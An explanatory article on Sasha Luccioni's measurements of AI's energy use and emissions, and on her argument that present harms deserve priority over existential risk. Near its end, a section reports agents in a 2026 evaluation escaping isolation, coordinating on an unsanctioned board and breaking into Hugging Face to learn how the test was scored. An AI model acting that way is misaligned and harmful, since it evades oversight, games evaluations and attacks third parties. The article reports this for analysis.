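# Sasha Luccioni on AI's environmental costs and existential risk

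## 2019–2022: Measuring the carbon footprint of training BLOOM

Alexandra Sasha Luccioni (born 1990) is a computer scientist who works out how much electricity AI systems use and the greenhouse gas emissions it causes. Her website lists her as co-founder and chief scientific officer of the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm she and Boris Gamazaychikov announced in May 2026. Before that, she led climate work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

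Luccioni argues that the people who build and buy AI should measure its environmental costs. Since 2023, she has also argued that the harms AI already does deserve attention before existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. By present harms she chiefly means emissions, the use of creators' work without consent, and discrimination. She started measuring about four years before she made the second argument, and the results gave her figures to support her case. She used one of them, 25 tonnes, in her 2023 TED talk.

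Luccioni was born in Soviet Ukraine, grew up in Canada and finished a doctorate in cognitive computing in Montreal in 2018. She worked briefly at the speech-software company Nuance and the bank Morgan Stanley before joining Mila, a Montreal AI institute, in 2019. There she worked with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on a project that used AI to generate pictures of what climate change could do to familiar places. She also began counting AI's emissions in 2019, and she has never treated this as contradicting her use of AI for climate work. In 2026 she was still recommending AI to companies, according to Goldman (2026) in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*. She advised them to pick small specialised models for tasks such as cutting a factory's energy use, where a giant general model would be overkill.

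### From a web calculator to CodeCarbon

Training is the long computation that produces a model, before anyone uses it. Running the finished model to answer a request is inference. Both happen mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once and draw a lot of power doing it. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, with Luccioni as one of three equal lead contributors, offered researchers a web calculator for training runs. The user enters the type of GPU, the number of hours and the location of the servers, and the calculator multiplies:

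emissions = power × time × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2eq an electricity grid emits per kilowatt-hour. CO2eq, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is a single unit for the warming effect of different greenhouse gases.

The team compared Quebec's grid, which emits 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, with one that runs only on fossil fuels and emits 820. The same training run could therefore emit 40 times as much on the second grid. Lacoste and colleagues cautioned that if most researchers moved their work to Quebec, the worldwide saving would be much less than a factor of 40, because the servers there would fill up and the remaining jobs would run elsewhere. They also pointed out that the calculator did not cover inference.

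In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), a mostly Google team with access to the company's own records, checked the calculator's estimates against their own. The calculator's figures were between 0.53 and 1.64 times theirs, which is decent on average but poor for any single model. The team also found that an earlier outside estimate of one Google project's emissions was 88 times too high, partly because the outside researchers did not know that Google had run most of the project's architecture search on small test tasks. Errors like this are a good reason to measure emissions while the machines are running.

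CodeCarbon, a free software package that Luccioni helped create, does this. It runs alongside a model's code. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, it samples the power draw of the processor, the GPU and the memory every 15 seconds by default. It multiplies each reading by the time elapsed, adds the results to get kilowatt-hours, and multiplies those by the carbon intensity of the local grid. A machine that draws a steady 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, which in France might mean 57 grams of CO2eq. If CodeCarbon cannot locate the machine, it uses the world average and reports 475 grams.

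CodeCarbon reads energy use directly from Nvidia's GPUs and often from main processors. When it cannot read a processor's counters, it estimates energy use from how busy the chip is. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that these estimates ranged from 60% too low to 190% too high on the machines its developers profiled. The software nearly always estimates memory's energy use. It includes cooling only if the user supplies a figure for it, and it leaves out hardware manufacturing.

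Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested both tools by running 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation plugged into a cheap energy meter. Both tools tracked the general pattern, with bigger models mostly using more power, but both made errors of up to 40%. The 2019 calculator's method assumes a constant draw (300 watts for this GPU), which was too high for the small models and far too low for the largest, which drew 534 watts. CodeCarbon read low every time because software cannot measure losses in the power supply or the draw of fans and other peripherals. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports a smaller gap on research servers, where CodeCarbon captured 80% and 96% of the wattmeter's reading in two experiments and came closer than the other tools. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026),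 on AI research in education, gives a usual shortfall of about 20%. These errors are tolerable when comparing a small model with one that uses a hundred times the energy, but they matter much more when two models use similar amounts.

### What it took to train BLOOM

Luccioni joined Hugging Face in 2021 and helped run the carbon working group of BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers. The workshop produced BLOOM, a language model that handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It has 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained it on Jean Zay, a publicly funded French supercomputer whose operators were willing to share usage records and let them run power tests.

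Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat used that access to count more than the electricity the GPUs used in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023), first released in November 2022. Emma Strubell, whose 2019 paper had started much of the discussion of AI's carbon emissions, called the study the "most thorough, honest, and knowledgeable analysis" of a large model's footprint so far, in a comment reprinted by MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35 list.

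The first part is the usual calculation. Training took 118 days on 384 GPUs on average, or 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Each GPU, an Nvidia A100, has a rated maximum of 400 watts:

1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh

433,196 kWh × 57 g/kWh = 24.69 tonnes of CO2eq

Luccioni and colleagues also measured the electricity a supercomputer uses just by being switched on, which most earlier studies would have left out. With the computing nodes off and only the network, storage and cooling running, the relevant part of Jean Zay drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the nodes on but leaving them idle added 64, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. So 91 of the 200 kilowatts kept the machine ready. Over the roughly 2,820 hours that 384 GPUs need to reach the GPU-hour total above, 91 kilowatts comes to 256,646 kWh, or 14.6 tonnes.

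The more common way to include overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which divides a data centre's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. Jean Zay's PUE was 1.2, meaning that cooling and other overhead added 20% to the electricity used by the computing equipment. Using this ratio would have added only about 5 tonnes, because PUE counts idle servers as computing equipment, not overhead.

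The last part is embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the equipment and are spread over its working life. The team found no published footprint for Jean Zay's HPE servers, so it used the figure for the most similar HPE model that had one, about 2,500 kg of CO2eq. Nvidia did not disclose a figure for its GPUs, so the team used an outside estimate of 150 kg each, which was a lower bound. Jean Zay's operators said they replace equipment after six years and keep it busy 85% of the time. That works out to 0.056 kg per server-hour and 0.003 kg per GPU-hour. BLOOM's share was 7.57 tonnes for the servers and 3.64 tonnes for the GPUs, or 11.2 tonnes in total. This excludes the manufacture of network switches and cooling equipment, for which the team lacked data.

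The total is about 50.5 tonnes (24.69 + 14.6 + 11.2). The kind of figure other developers were reporting would therefore have left out about half of BLOOM's training footprint.

The study's own power readings suggest that the 50.5-tonne total is a little high. The 400 watts per GPU is a maximum, and 109 kilowatts over 384 GPUs is only about 284 watts each. If the 200-kilowatt reading covers the same machines, the whole system used about 564,000 kWh during training, while the paper's two electricity figures add up to 690,000. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about 43 tonnes. A different estimate of the grid's carbon intensity could raise the total by more than that. The 2019 calculator's data put Paris at 105 grams per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate the 24.69 tonnes becomes 45. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives a total of 81 tonnes. It agrees on the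 GPUs' electricity and on manufacturing but puts idle consumption at 45 tonnes without showing how. The 14.6 tonnes is the better figure for idle consumption because it is based on a power reading and a running time. Luccioni and colleagues said they were more interested in the relative size of each part than in an exact sum.

BigScience also trained smaller models to settle on a design, including one with 104 billion parameters that emitted 15 tonnes. The project's active computing emitted 66 tonnes in total, and the final BLOOM run accounted for 37% of that. Quoting 25 tonnes as the emissions from creating BLOOM therefore leaves out most of the experiments, as well as the idle power and the hardware.

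### Why GPT-3 came out at 20 times as much

The study then compared BLOOM with three other large models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's OPT. It left out idle power and manufacturing to make the comparison fairer.

| Model | Electricity (MWh) | Carbon intensity (g CO2eq/kWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2eq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 429 | 502 |
| Gopher | 1,066 | 330 | 352 |
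| OPT | 324 | 231 | 70 |
| BLOOM | 433 | 57 | 25 |

Training GPT-3 emitted 20 times as much carbon as training BLOOM. GPT-3 used about 3 times as much electricity, and its grid emitted about 7.5 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour, so the grid explains more of the gap than the energy use does. BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants that emit very little. On the French grid, GPT-3's electricity would have caused about 73 tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions.

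Multiplying the ratios for electricity (3) and carbon intensity (7.5) gives more than 22, not 20, because the table treats data-centre overhead inconsistently. Its GPT-3 figures come from Patterson and colleagues, who reported 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes, both including 10% for overhead. The BLOOM study removed the overhead from the emissions, giving 502 tonnes, but left it in the electricity. Without overhead, GPT-3 used about 1,170 MWh, or 2.7 times BLOOM's 433 MWh, and 2.7 times 7.5 is about 20. The carbon intensity of 429 grams per kWh is also an approximation, because it is the US average for electricity and not a reading for the data centre where GPT-3 trained.

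OPT emitted nearly three times as much as BLOOM while using a quarter less electricity. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later family of models, removes the effect of location by assuming that every model trained on the average US grid, at 385 grams per kilowatt-hour. On that grid, going by the electricity in the table, BLOOM would have emitted about 167 tonnes and OPT about 125. Actual emissions, which reflect BLOOM's use of the French grid, are the right measure of climate impact, but an engineer who wants to know which training run was more efficient should compare electricity use. Estimates made without knowing the location can be badly wrong. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) relies on general assumptions about where BLOOM trained and on what power mix, and gets 220 tonnes.

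All of these figures are now old. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has long since replaced, *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites an estimate of 7,200 MWh and 3,088 tonnes, while *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* gives about 15,000 tonnes. Even the lower estimate is more than 100 times BLOOM's 25 tonnes, and the fivefold gap between the two suggests how imprecise outside estimates are when a developer does not publish its numbers.

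### A first attempt at the cost of answering

Luccioni and colleagues also measured how much energy BLOOM consumed while people were using it. They ran the model on a rented Google Cloud machine with 16 GPUs, opened it to user requests, and tracked its energy use with CodeCarbon for about 18 days. BLOOM handled 230,768 requests, around 558 an hour, and the machine used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request.

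The team estimated that roughly 75% of the energy went to keeping the model loaded rather than answering requests. A model of BLOOM's size has to stay in GPU memory to be ready for the next request, and the machine used about 0.28 kWh every ten minutes even when none arrived. Each GPU drew between 78 and 171 watts, less than half of its rated 400.

The machine was in the central United States, where the grid emitted 394 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour, so it emitted about 19 kg of CO2eq a day. At that rate, it would have taken about three and a half years to match the 24.69 tonnes from training. This was one lightly used copy of the model, and inference for a popular service would emit more because it runs many copies and keeps them busy.

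For the same reason, the 4 watt-hour average is a poor guide to how much energy a request uses on a busy service. If three quarters of the energy was fixed, each request itself used only about 1 watt-hour, and the other 3 were its share of the energy the machine used while waiting. With ten times the traffic on the same machine, and all else equal, the average would fall to about 1.3 watt-hours. The test also handled each request as it came in, whereas a busy service can batch requests so that its GPUs work on several at once, which further lowers the energy per request.

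## 2023: The argument that present harms should come before existential risk

Luccioni and colleagues released the BLOOM study in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By the following spring, the public argument about AI had turned to whether people could keep control of it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs would not. More than 31,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Luccioni had worked with in Montreal, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

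Luccioni told Vice's technology site Motherboard that the letter was "essentially misdirection", in a comment that the blog Birchtree reproduces. In a fuller reply in WIRED, she called the pause vague and unworkable and the risks hypothetical. She argued that focusing on those risks draws attention away from harms already under way, such as algorithmic discrimination and predictive policing (the use of software to forecast crime). She thought that transparency, outside audits and rules on deployment would do more good.

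She had a point about vagueness, since the letter gave no way to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), dated 31 March, the institute suggested going by the total computation in a training run, and stressed that the pause would affect only the few developers capable of runs that large. That is more workable than stopping AI research in general. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that none of the labs paused, and doubt that they would behave better with more at stake.

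The charge that the risks were hypothetical fits only part of the letter. The Future of Life Institute asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away their jobs, outnumber and outsmart them, or take control of civilisation. Propaganda and job losses were hardly remote worries in 2023. However, the letter's text never mentions discrimination, policing or emissions, so Luccioni was right about what it left out. The FAQ added discrimination and environmental damage to the list of concerns.

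The two sides were fairly close on remedies. Luccioni wanted companies to reveal more about their training data and their models' capabilities, and wanted laws on where and when they could use the models. The institute wanted independent audits, new regulators and liability for harm. An auditor with access to a model could check both whether it was racially biased and whether it could help make weapons. They disagreed mostly about timing, since a rule on deployment applies to a model that already exists, whereas a pause would have stopped a company from training it.

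### The 2023 TED talk

Luccioni took the argument to a much larger audience with *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think* (2023), a ten-minute TED talk posted on YouTube in November. She began with an email from a stranger saying her work would end humanity. She answered that she didn't know what would happen in 10 or 20 years, "and nobody really does", but she did know about harms happening now. She described three of them and a tool for investigating each.

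Luccioni's tool for measuring emissions was CodeCarbon, and her example was BLOOM. She said that training it had emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, like driving a car five times around the planet. That distance is about 200,000 kilometres, which works out to a reasonable 125 grams per kilometre. The 25 tonnes covers only active computing, about half of her study's total. She granted that the number might not sound like much, but she worried that larger models emitted far more and that the companies behind them weren't measuring or disclosing it.

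To illustrate the use of creators' work without consent, she showed Have I Been Trained?, a search tool from the artist-founded organisation Spawning AI. People can use it to search for pictures of themselves or their work in the enormous image collections that developers use for training. Luccioni searched one called LAION-5B and found two pictures of herself and many of other women, probably also called Sasha. The artist Karla Ortiz found her own work, and she and two other artists used the results as evidence in a copyright lawsuit against AI companies.

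Her first example of bias came from the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who found that face recognition systems did much worse on women of colour than on white men. Police relying on such a system falsely accused Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, of carjacking. Luccioni's own tool, the Stable Bias Explorer, lets anyone see how image generators depict people in 150 professions. The generators showed lawyers and chief executives as men almost every time, a higher share than in US labour statistics.

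These tools find harm and sometimes measure it, but others have to repair it. Ortiz still had to sue, and Luccioni admitted that nobody had yet used her explorer to write legislation. She argued that companies, lawmakers and users can't make good choices without this information. She closed with her reply to the stranger, that focusing on AI's existential risks is "a distraction from its current, very tangible impacts".

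### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

It is hard to dispute that nobody knows what AI will do in 10 or 20 years. But that also means nobody knows that the existential risk is small, so uncertainty alone can't justify giving it low priority.

A rough way to compare efforts to reduce two harms is to multiply the chance of each harm by its size and by the share of the risk that the effort would remove. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction. If that estimate is fifty times too high, the real chance is 0.1%, and with about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is still 8 million lives. Work that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 8,000 lives on average.

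Luccioni's case is strongest on the last of those factors. In 2023, a programmer could install CodeCarbon, move a job to a cleaner grid and see the estimated emissions fall, but nobody had a comparable way to measure existential risk. It's reasonable to put effort where you can tell whether it is working, and her emphasis on tools comes close to making this argument. The argument doesn't depend on existential risk being imaginary, but it gets weaker as researchers find better ways to test for dangerous behaviour.

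Bengio drew the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. In *Personal and psychological dimensions of AI researchers confronting AI catastrophic risks* (2023), he wrote that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers also have to take precautions before they are sure. Climate policy already works like this. AlgorithmWatch's *Community Building* (2023) reports that Luccioni considers the climate crisis the greatest global challenge, but much of the damage from carbon dioxide emitted today will come decades from now. The reason to cut emissions is therefore largely to prevent future harm, even though nobody can say exactly how bad it will be.

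Climate scientists have measured warming and well-tested physics to go on, whereas in 2023 the case for extinction by AI rested mostly on argument. Someone could fairly give it less weight for that reason, but giving it almost none requires a positive reason to think the risk is tiny. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by other AI researchers, gives one, which is that a superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity and chips and so would have reason to keep them around. Swoboda and colleagues reply that such a system could get what it needed by persuasion or hacking, though neither side had much evidence at the time.

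### Whether the two concerns compete

The distraction claim is easier to test, at least in part, because it is about people's attention. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about existential risk. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same. Across the three experiments, participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

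People worried more about immediate risks than existential ones. In June they rated AI as more capable of causing the immediate risks, and rated those risks as more likely, but rated the impact of the two kinds about the same. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

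The May experiment gave weak evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. People who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, people who read them rated it 0.11 points higher, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.45. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as big as the one in May unlikely.

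These findings concern opinions that people gave in a survey after reading five headlines. A participant can rate both problems nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a parliament has limited sitting days. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure funding, lawmaking or lobbying, or the effect of hearing about extinction for months. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating their result as a refutation of the distraction claim. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

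Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction claim into steps. Talk of existential risk would have to raise hype and investment, give technology executives control of policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, and turn lawmakers' attention there too. These effects would then have to take attention from present harms. They found little support for any of the steps. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it had held steady or grown.

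One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the paper's examples for themselves. The examples are decent evidence that attention to present harms didn't collapse. They can't show how much attention those harms would otherwise have received, because interest in nearly everything to do with AI jumped after ChatGPT. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing about existential risk, and the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit did put existential risk first. The distraction claim is more plausible for a summit than for an opinion survey, because a summit has a fixed agenda.

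Bengio told TIME that he had spoken up about AI and human rights for much longer than about existential risk, and saw no conflict between the two. He compared them to adapting to climate change and limiting it. The comparison is good, but a coastal city that needs both sea walls and lower emissions still has to divide its budget. The organisers of a May 2023 statement on extinction risk argued in TIME that the two sets of problems share causes. Luccioni and the institute both identified one such cause, the opacity of AI systems. In her talk, she called these systems "black boxes" that even their creators can't fully explain, and in the pause letter, the institute wanted developers to step back from "unpredictable black-box models".

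Even people who fear extinction may have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that people become more concerned about AI when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. But their list differs from Luccioni's and doesn't include emissions.

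### Autonomous agents and the events of 2026

In February 2025, Luccioni co-wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper about losing control of AI. It defines an AI agent as software that can make plans suited to its context in unpredictable environments, and it sorts agents into five levels. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it picks which tools to run and with what inputs; at the fourth, it decides whether to keep going; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Through the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders, but they lose that protection at the fifth.

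The paper drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, rather than an experiment, to judge how 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, fare as autonomy increases. Its main concern was safety. It warned that actions that look harmless individually could combine into something dangerous, and compared this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal. It also cited a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. The paper argued that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) should never have full autonomy.

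This is much closer to the pause letter than Luccioni's 2023 reply was. Unlike the letter, the paper doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. Companies were already selling agents, so its argument could be based on how those agents worked.

In her second TED talk, *We're doing AI all wrong. Here's how to get it right* (October 2025), Luccioni said that the promise that AI will transform humanity's future and the prediction that it will end humanity were both wrong, and that both distracted from the damage AI was doing to people and the planet. In 2023 she had said only that nobody knew. She gave no new argument against extinction risk in the talk. She mostly criticised the promise, because companies were using the pursuit of superintelligence to justify enormous data centres. People who fear superintelligence have their own reasons to oppose that pursuit, as the pause letter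 shows.

In 2023 Luccioni called language models "simply stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper for systems that string words together from statistical patterns without regard to meaning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody had written that proof down before, so Claude had no existing version to repeat. Even if Claude understands nothing, "parrot" is now a poor description of what such systems can do, and the risk depends on what they can do.

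The other change concerns control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, Luccioni's former employer. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

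So agents have now evaded restrictions and acted together against an outside target. Breaking into a company to learn about a test is still very far from overpowering humanity, and the incident doesn't show that extinction is likely. But it fits the warning from Mitchell and colleagues quite closely. They describe full autonomy as writing and running new code and, more strictly, as doing so beyond predefined constraints. An ordinary coding agent in a sealed test environment meets only the first description, while the agents that reached Hugging Face also met the second.

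The break-in also exposes a gap in the remedy Luccioni preferred in 2023, because rules on where and when companies may deploy a model don't obviously cover one that escapes during testing. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the European Union's AI Act. Outside audits, which Luccioni wanted and the pause letter also proposed, could cover the testing stage if auditors had access before release.

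## 2023–2024: Measuring the energy that models use when they answer

The 18-day BLOOM test covered only one model on one machine, so it didn't show how much energy other models use to answer or how that varies by task. A developer trains a model once but may run it billions of times, so inference could easily use more energy than training. The few available company figures differed widely. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use to inference in 2022, while Meta had put inference at about a third of its machine-learning carbon footprint the year before.

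Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, made what they described as the first systematic comparison of the energy that different kinds of model use during inference. They released the paper as a preprint in November 2023 and published it in 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They wanted to know how energy use depends on the task, and how it changes when a company replaces a single-purpose model with a general-purpose one.

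The team tested 88 models from Hugging Face's public collection. Eighty were task-specific, trained or fine-tuned for a single job, and eight were multi-purpose models that follow written instructions. The task-specific models were the eight most downloaded suitable ones for each of ten tasks, which ranged from classifying text to generating images. Each task had three datasets, making 30 in all. Each run used 1,000 inputs from one dataset, and the team repeated every run ten times.

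All the experiments ran on one Nvidia A100 GPU in an Amazon data centre in Oregon, and CodeCarbon recorded the energy they used. The models processed one input at a time. The whole project used 755 kWh, less than 0.2% of the energy that the GPUs consumed during BLOOM's training.

Luccioni and colleagues give the carbon intensity of the Oregon grid as 297.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the emissions and energy use they report for individual models imply about 139. If 297.6 is right, the reported emissions should be roughly twice as high. The discrepancy doesn't affect the energy figures or the ratios between models.

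### Why generating takes more energy than classifying

On average, 1,000 inferences took 0.002 kWh for text classification, 0.047 kWh for text generation and 2.907 kWh for image generation. Generating an image took over a thousand times as much energy, on average, as classifying text.

A text classifier reads a film review and picks from a short list of labels, such as positive and negative. A text generator picks a token, a word or part of a word, from its entire vocabulary, then adds it to the text and runs again to get the next one. In this study, the generators produced ten tokens per input and used about 15 times as much energy as models that filled in one missing word.

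On the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Luccioni compared how an older system and a generative model answer a question about the capital of Canada. The older system turns the question into numbers and looks for stored text with similar numbers, which is quick enough to run on a laptop. The generative model writes "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" one word at a time, and a longer sentence takes more computation.

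The task affected emissions more than the size of the model did. A small image generator with about 500 million parameters emitted 100 grams of CO2eq per 1,000 images, while a model that classifies text emitted about 0.6 grams per 1,000 texts. Image generators produce raw pixels, and the ones in the study run their network many times to refine a single picture.

### Task-specific and multi-purpose models

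The multi-purpose models were four BLOOMz models and four Flan-T5 models. The BLOOMz models, which range from 560 million to 7 billion parameters, are smaller relatives of BLOOM that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The Flan-T5 models range from 222 million to 11 billion parameters. Luccioni and colleagues compared both families with task-specific models on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering a question from a passage, and summarising. The size of the gap in energy use depends heavily on the models and the task.

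| Task | Task-specific (g CO2eq per 1,000) | Multi-purpose (g CO2eq per 1,000) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | 0.32 (a BERT model) | 4.67 (BLOOMz-7B) | 14.6 |
| Sentiment classification | 0.32 (the same BERT model) | 2.66 (Flan-T5-XL) | 8.3 |
| Question answering | 0.70 (a large BERT model) | 2.34 (BLOOMz-560M) | 3.3 |
| Question answering, SciQ dataset | 0.3 (the most efficient) | 10 | 33 |
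| Summarisation | 4–10 | 20–30 | 2–7.5 |

BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that developers have adapted for many narrow jobs. Its large version has about 340 million parameters. The smallest Flan-T5 has fewer, but it emitted 2.36 grams on question answering, over three times as much as BERT, so size can't fully explain the difference in emissions. Size may explain most of the difference in summarisation, because task-specific and general-purpose models both have to generate text there, and the largest task-specific summariser had 600 million parameters, compared with 11 billion for the largest Flan-T5.

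Model size had a surprisingly weak effect on energy use within each family. BLOOMz-7B has more than 12 times as many parameters as BLOOMz-560M but used less than twice as much energy per inference (0.104 against 0.054 watt-hours). One likely reason is that the readings include the idle power of the other GPUs in the machine, as the published version notes. This idle power makes up a larger share of the total when the working GPU draws little, so it probably makes small models look less efficient than they are and narrows the gaps in the table.

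BLOOMz's emissions rose faster than Flan-T5's as summaries got longer. The models produced about 9 to 14 tokens in summarisation, compared with about one in sentiment classification. On average across the three tasks, the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMz emitted more than the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5.

Some of the lower-emission models did the job badly, so the emissions figures alone don't show which model is the better choice. The multi-purpose models had higher average accuracy in text classification. Averaged over the three datasets, the BERT model that emitted 0.32 grams got about 22% of reviews wrong, and BLOOMz-7B got about 4% wrong. A company that cares about those errors might accept 14.6 times the carbon.

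But another task-specific model in the test, a large English-only one, got 8% wrong. The task-specific classifiers all used fairly similar amounts of energy, so that model almost certainly used a small fraction of what BLOOMz-7B did. There is still a case for using a small model to sort English reviews, though with a slightly higher error rate.

In question answering, which kind of model scored higher depended on the dataset. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the task-specific models scored below 50% and every BLOOMz model scored above 90%. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage, the task-specific models scored 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, while the BLOOMz models scored 0.43 to 0.54. Luccioni and colleagues warn that the two kinds of model are hard to score on the same terms, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. The 33-fold gap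 comes from SciQ, where the more efficient task-specific models did worst.

Luccioni and colleagues saw no convincing evidence that well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation need generative models. Their conclusion is reasonable for sorting reviews, although the absolute saving is small. Classifying a million reviews with the BERT model instead of BLOOMz-7B would save about 4 kilograms of CO2eq, which an average American petrol car emits in about 11 miles, or about 9 kilograms at the higher carbon intensity.

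### The "14 times" in the TED talk

Luccioni had used a result from this work in her 2023 TED talk, which TED posted about three weeks before the preprint came out. She said that replacing a smaller model with a larger language model "emits 14 times more carbon for the same task", such as telling a knock-knock joke.

The figure of 14 does not appear in the paper. It very probably comes from dividing BLOOMz-7B's 4.67 grams by the BERT model's 0.32, which gives 14.6. No other pair of models that the paper singles out gives a ratio close to 14. If so, the figure applies to deciding whether reviews are positive. The BERT model can't tell a joke, because it can only output a rating. Summarising is the nearest of the three tasks to telling a joke, and there the gap was a factor of somewhere between 2 and 7.5, with much of it due to model size.

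### When answering overtakes training

Luccioni and colleagues also estimated how many answers a model must give before inference has used as much energy as creating the model did. For BLOOMz-7B the sum is:

51,686 kWh (training) + 7,571 kWh (fine-tuning) = 59,257 kWh

59,257 kWh ÷ 0.0001 kWh per answer = 592,570,000 answers

For BLOOMz-560M, the break-even point is about 205 million requests. The team cited an estimate that ChatGPT had at least 10 million users a day at its peak. If each user sent one request a day, BLOOMz-7B would reach its break-even point of 593 million requests in 59 days. The team inferred that ChatGPT's inference would use more energy than its training had within weeks or months. That's plausible, but ChatGPT ran on larger models, and OpenAI hadn't published how much energy it used for training or for each request.

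The number of requests needed to use as much energy as training also depends on how busy the machine is. BLOOM itself took 433,196 kWh to train, counting only the GPUs, and used about 4 watt-hours per request in the 18-day test. At that rate, it would take about 108 million requests to match the training energy. Excluding the energy used while waiting for requests leaves about 1 watt-hour per request, which raises the total to about 433 million.

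The study's figures are hard to apply to a commercial chatbot. The largest multi-purpose model tested had 11 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in the earlier GPT-3. The text generators wrote ten tokens, whereas a chatbot often writes hundreds, which would raise the energy used per answer. Commercial services also batch requests and may run on more efficient chips, both of which would lower it. The team tested one type of GPU and no commercial chatbot, and said that its results did not represent every way of deploying a model.

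### One image and one phone charge

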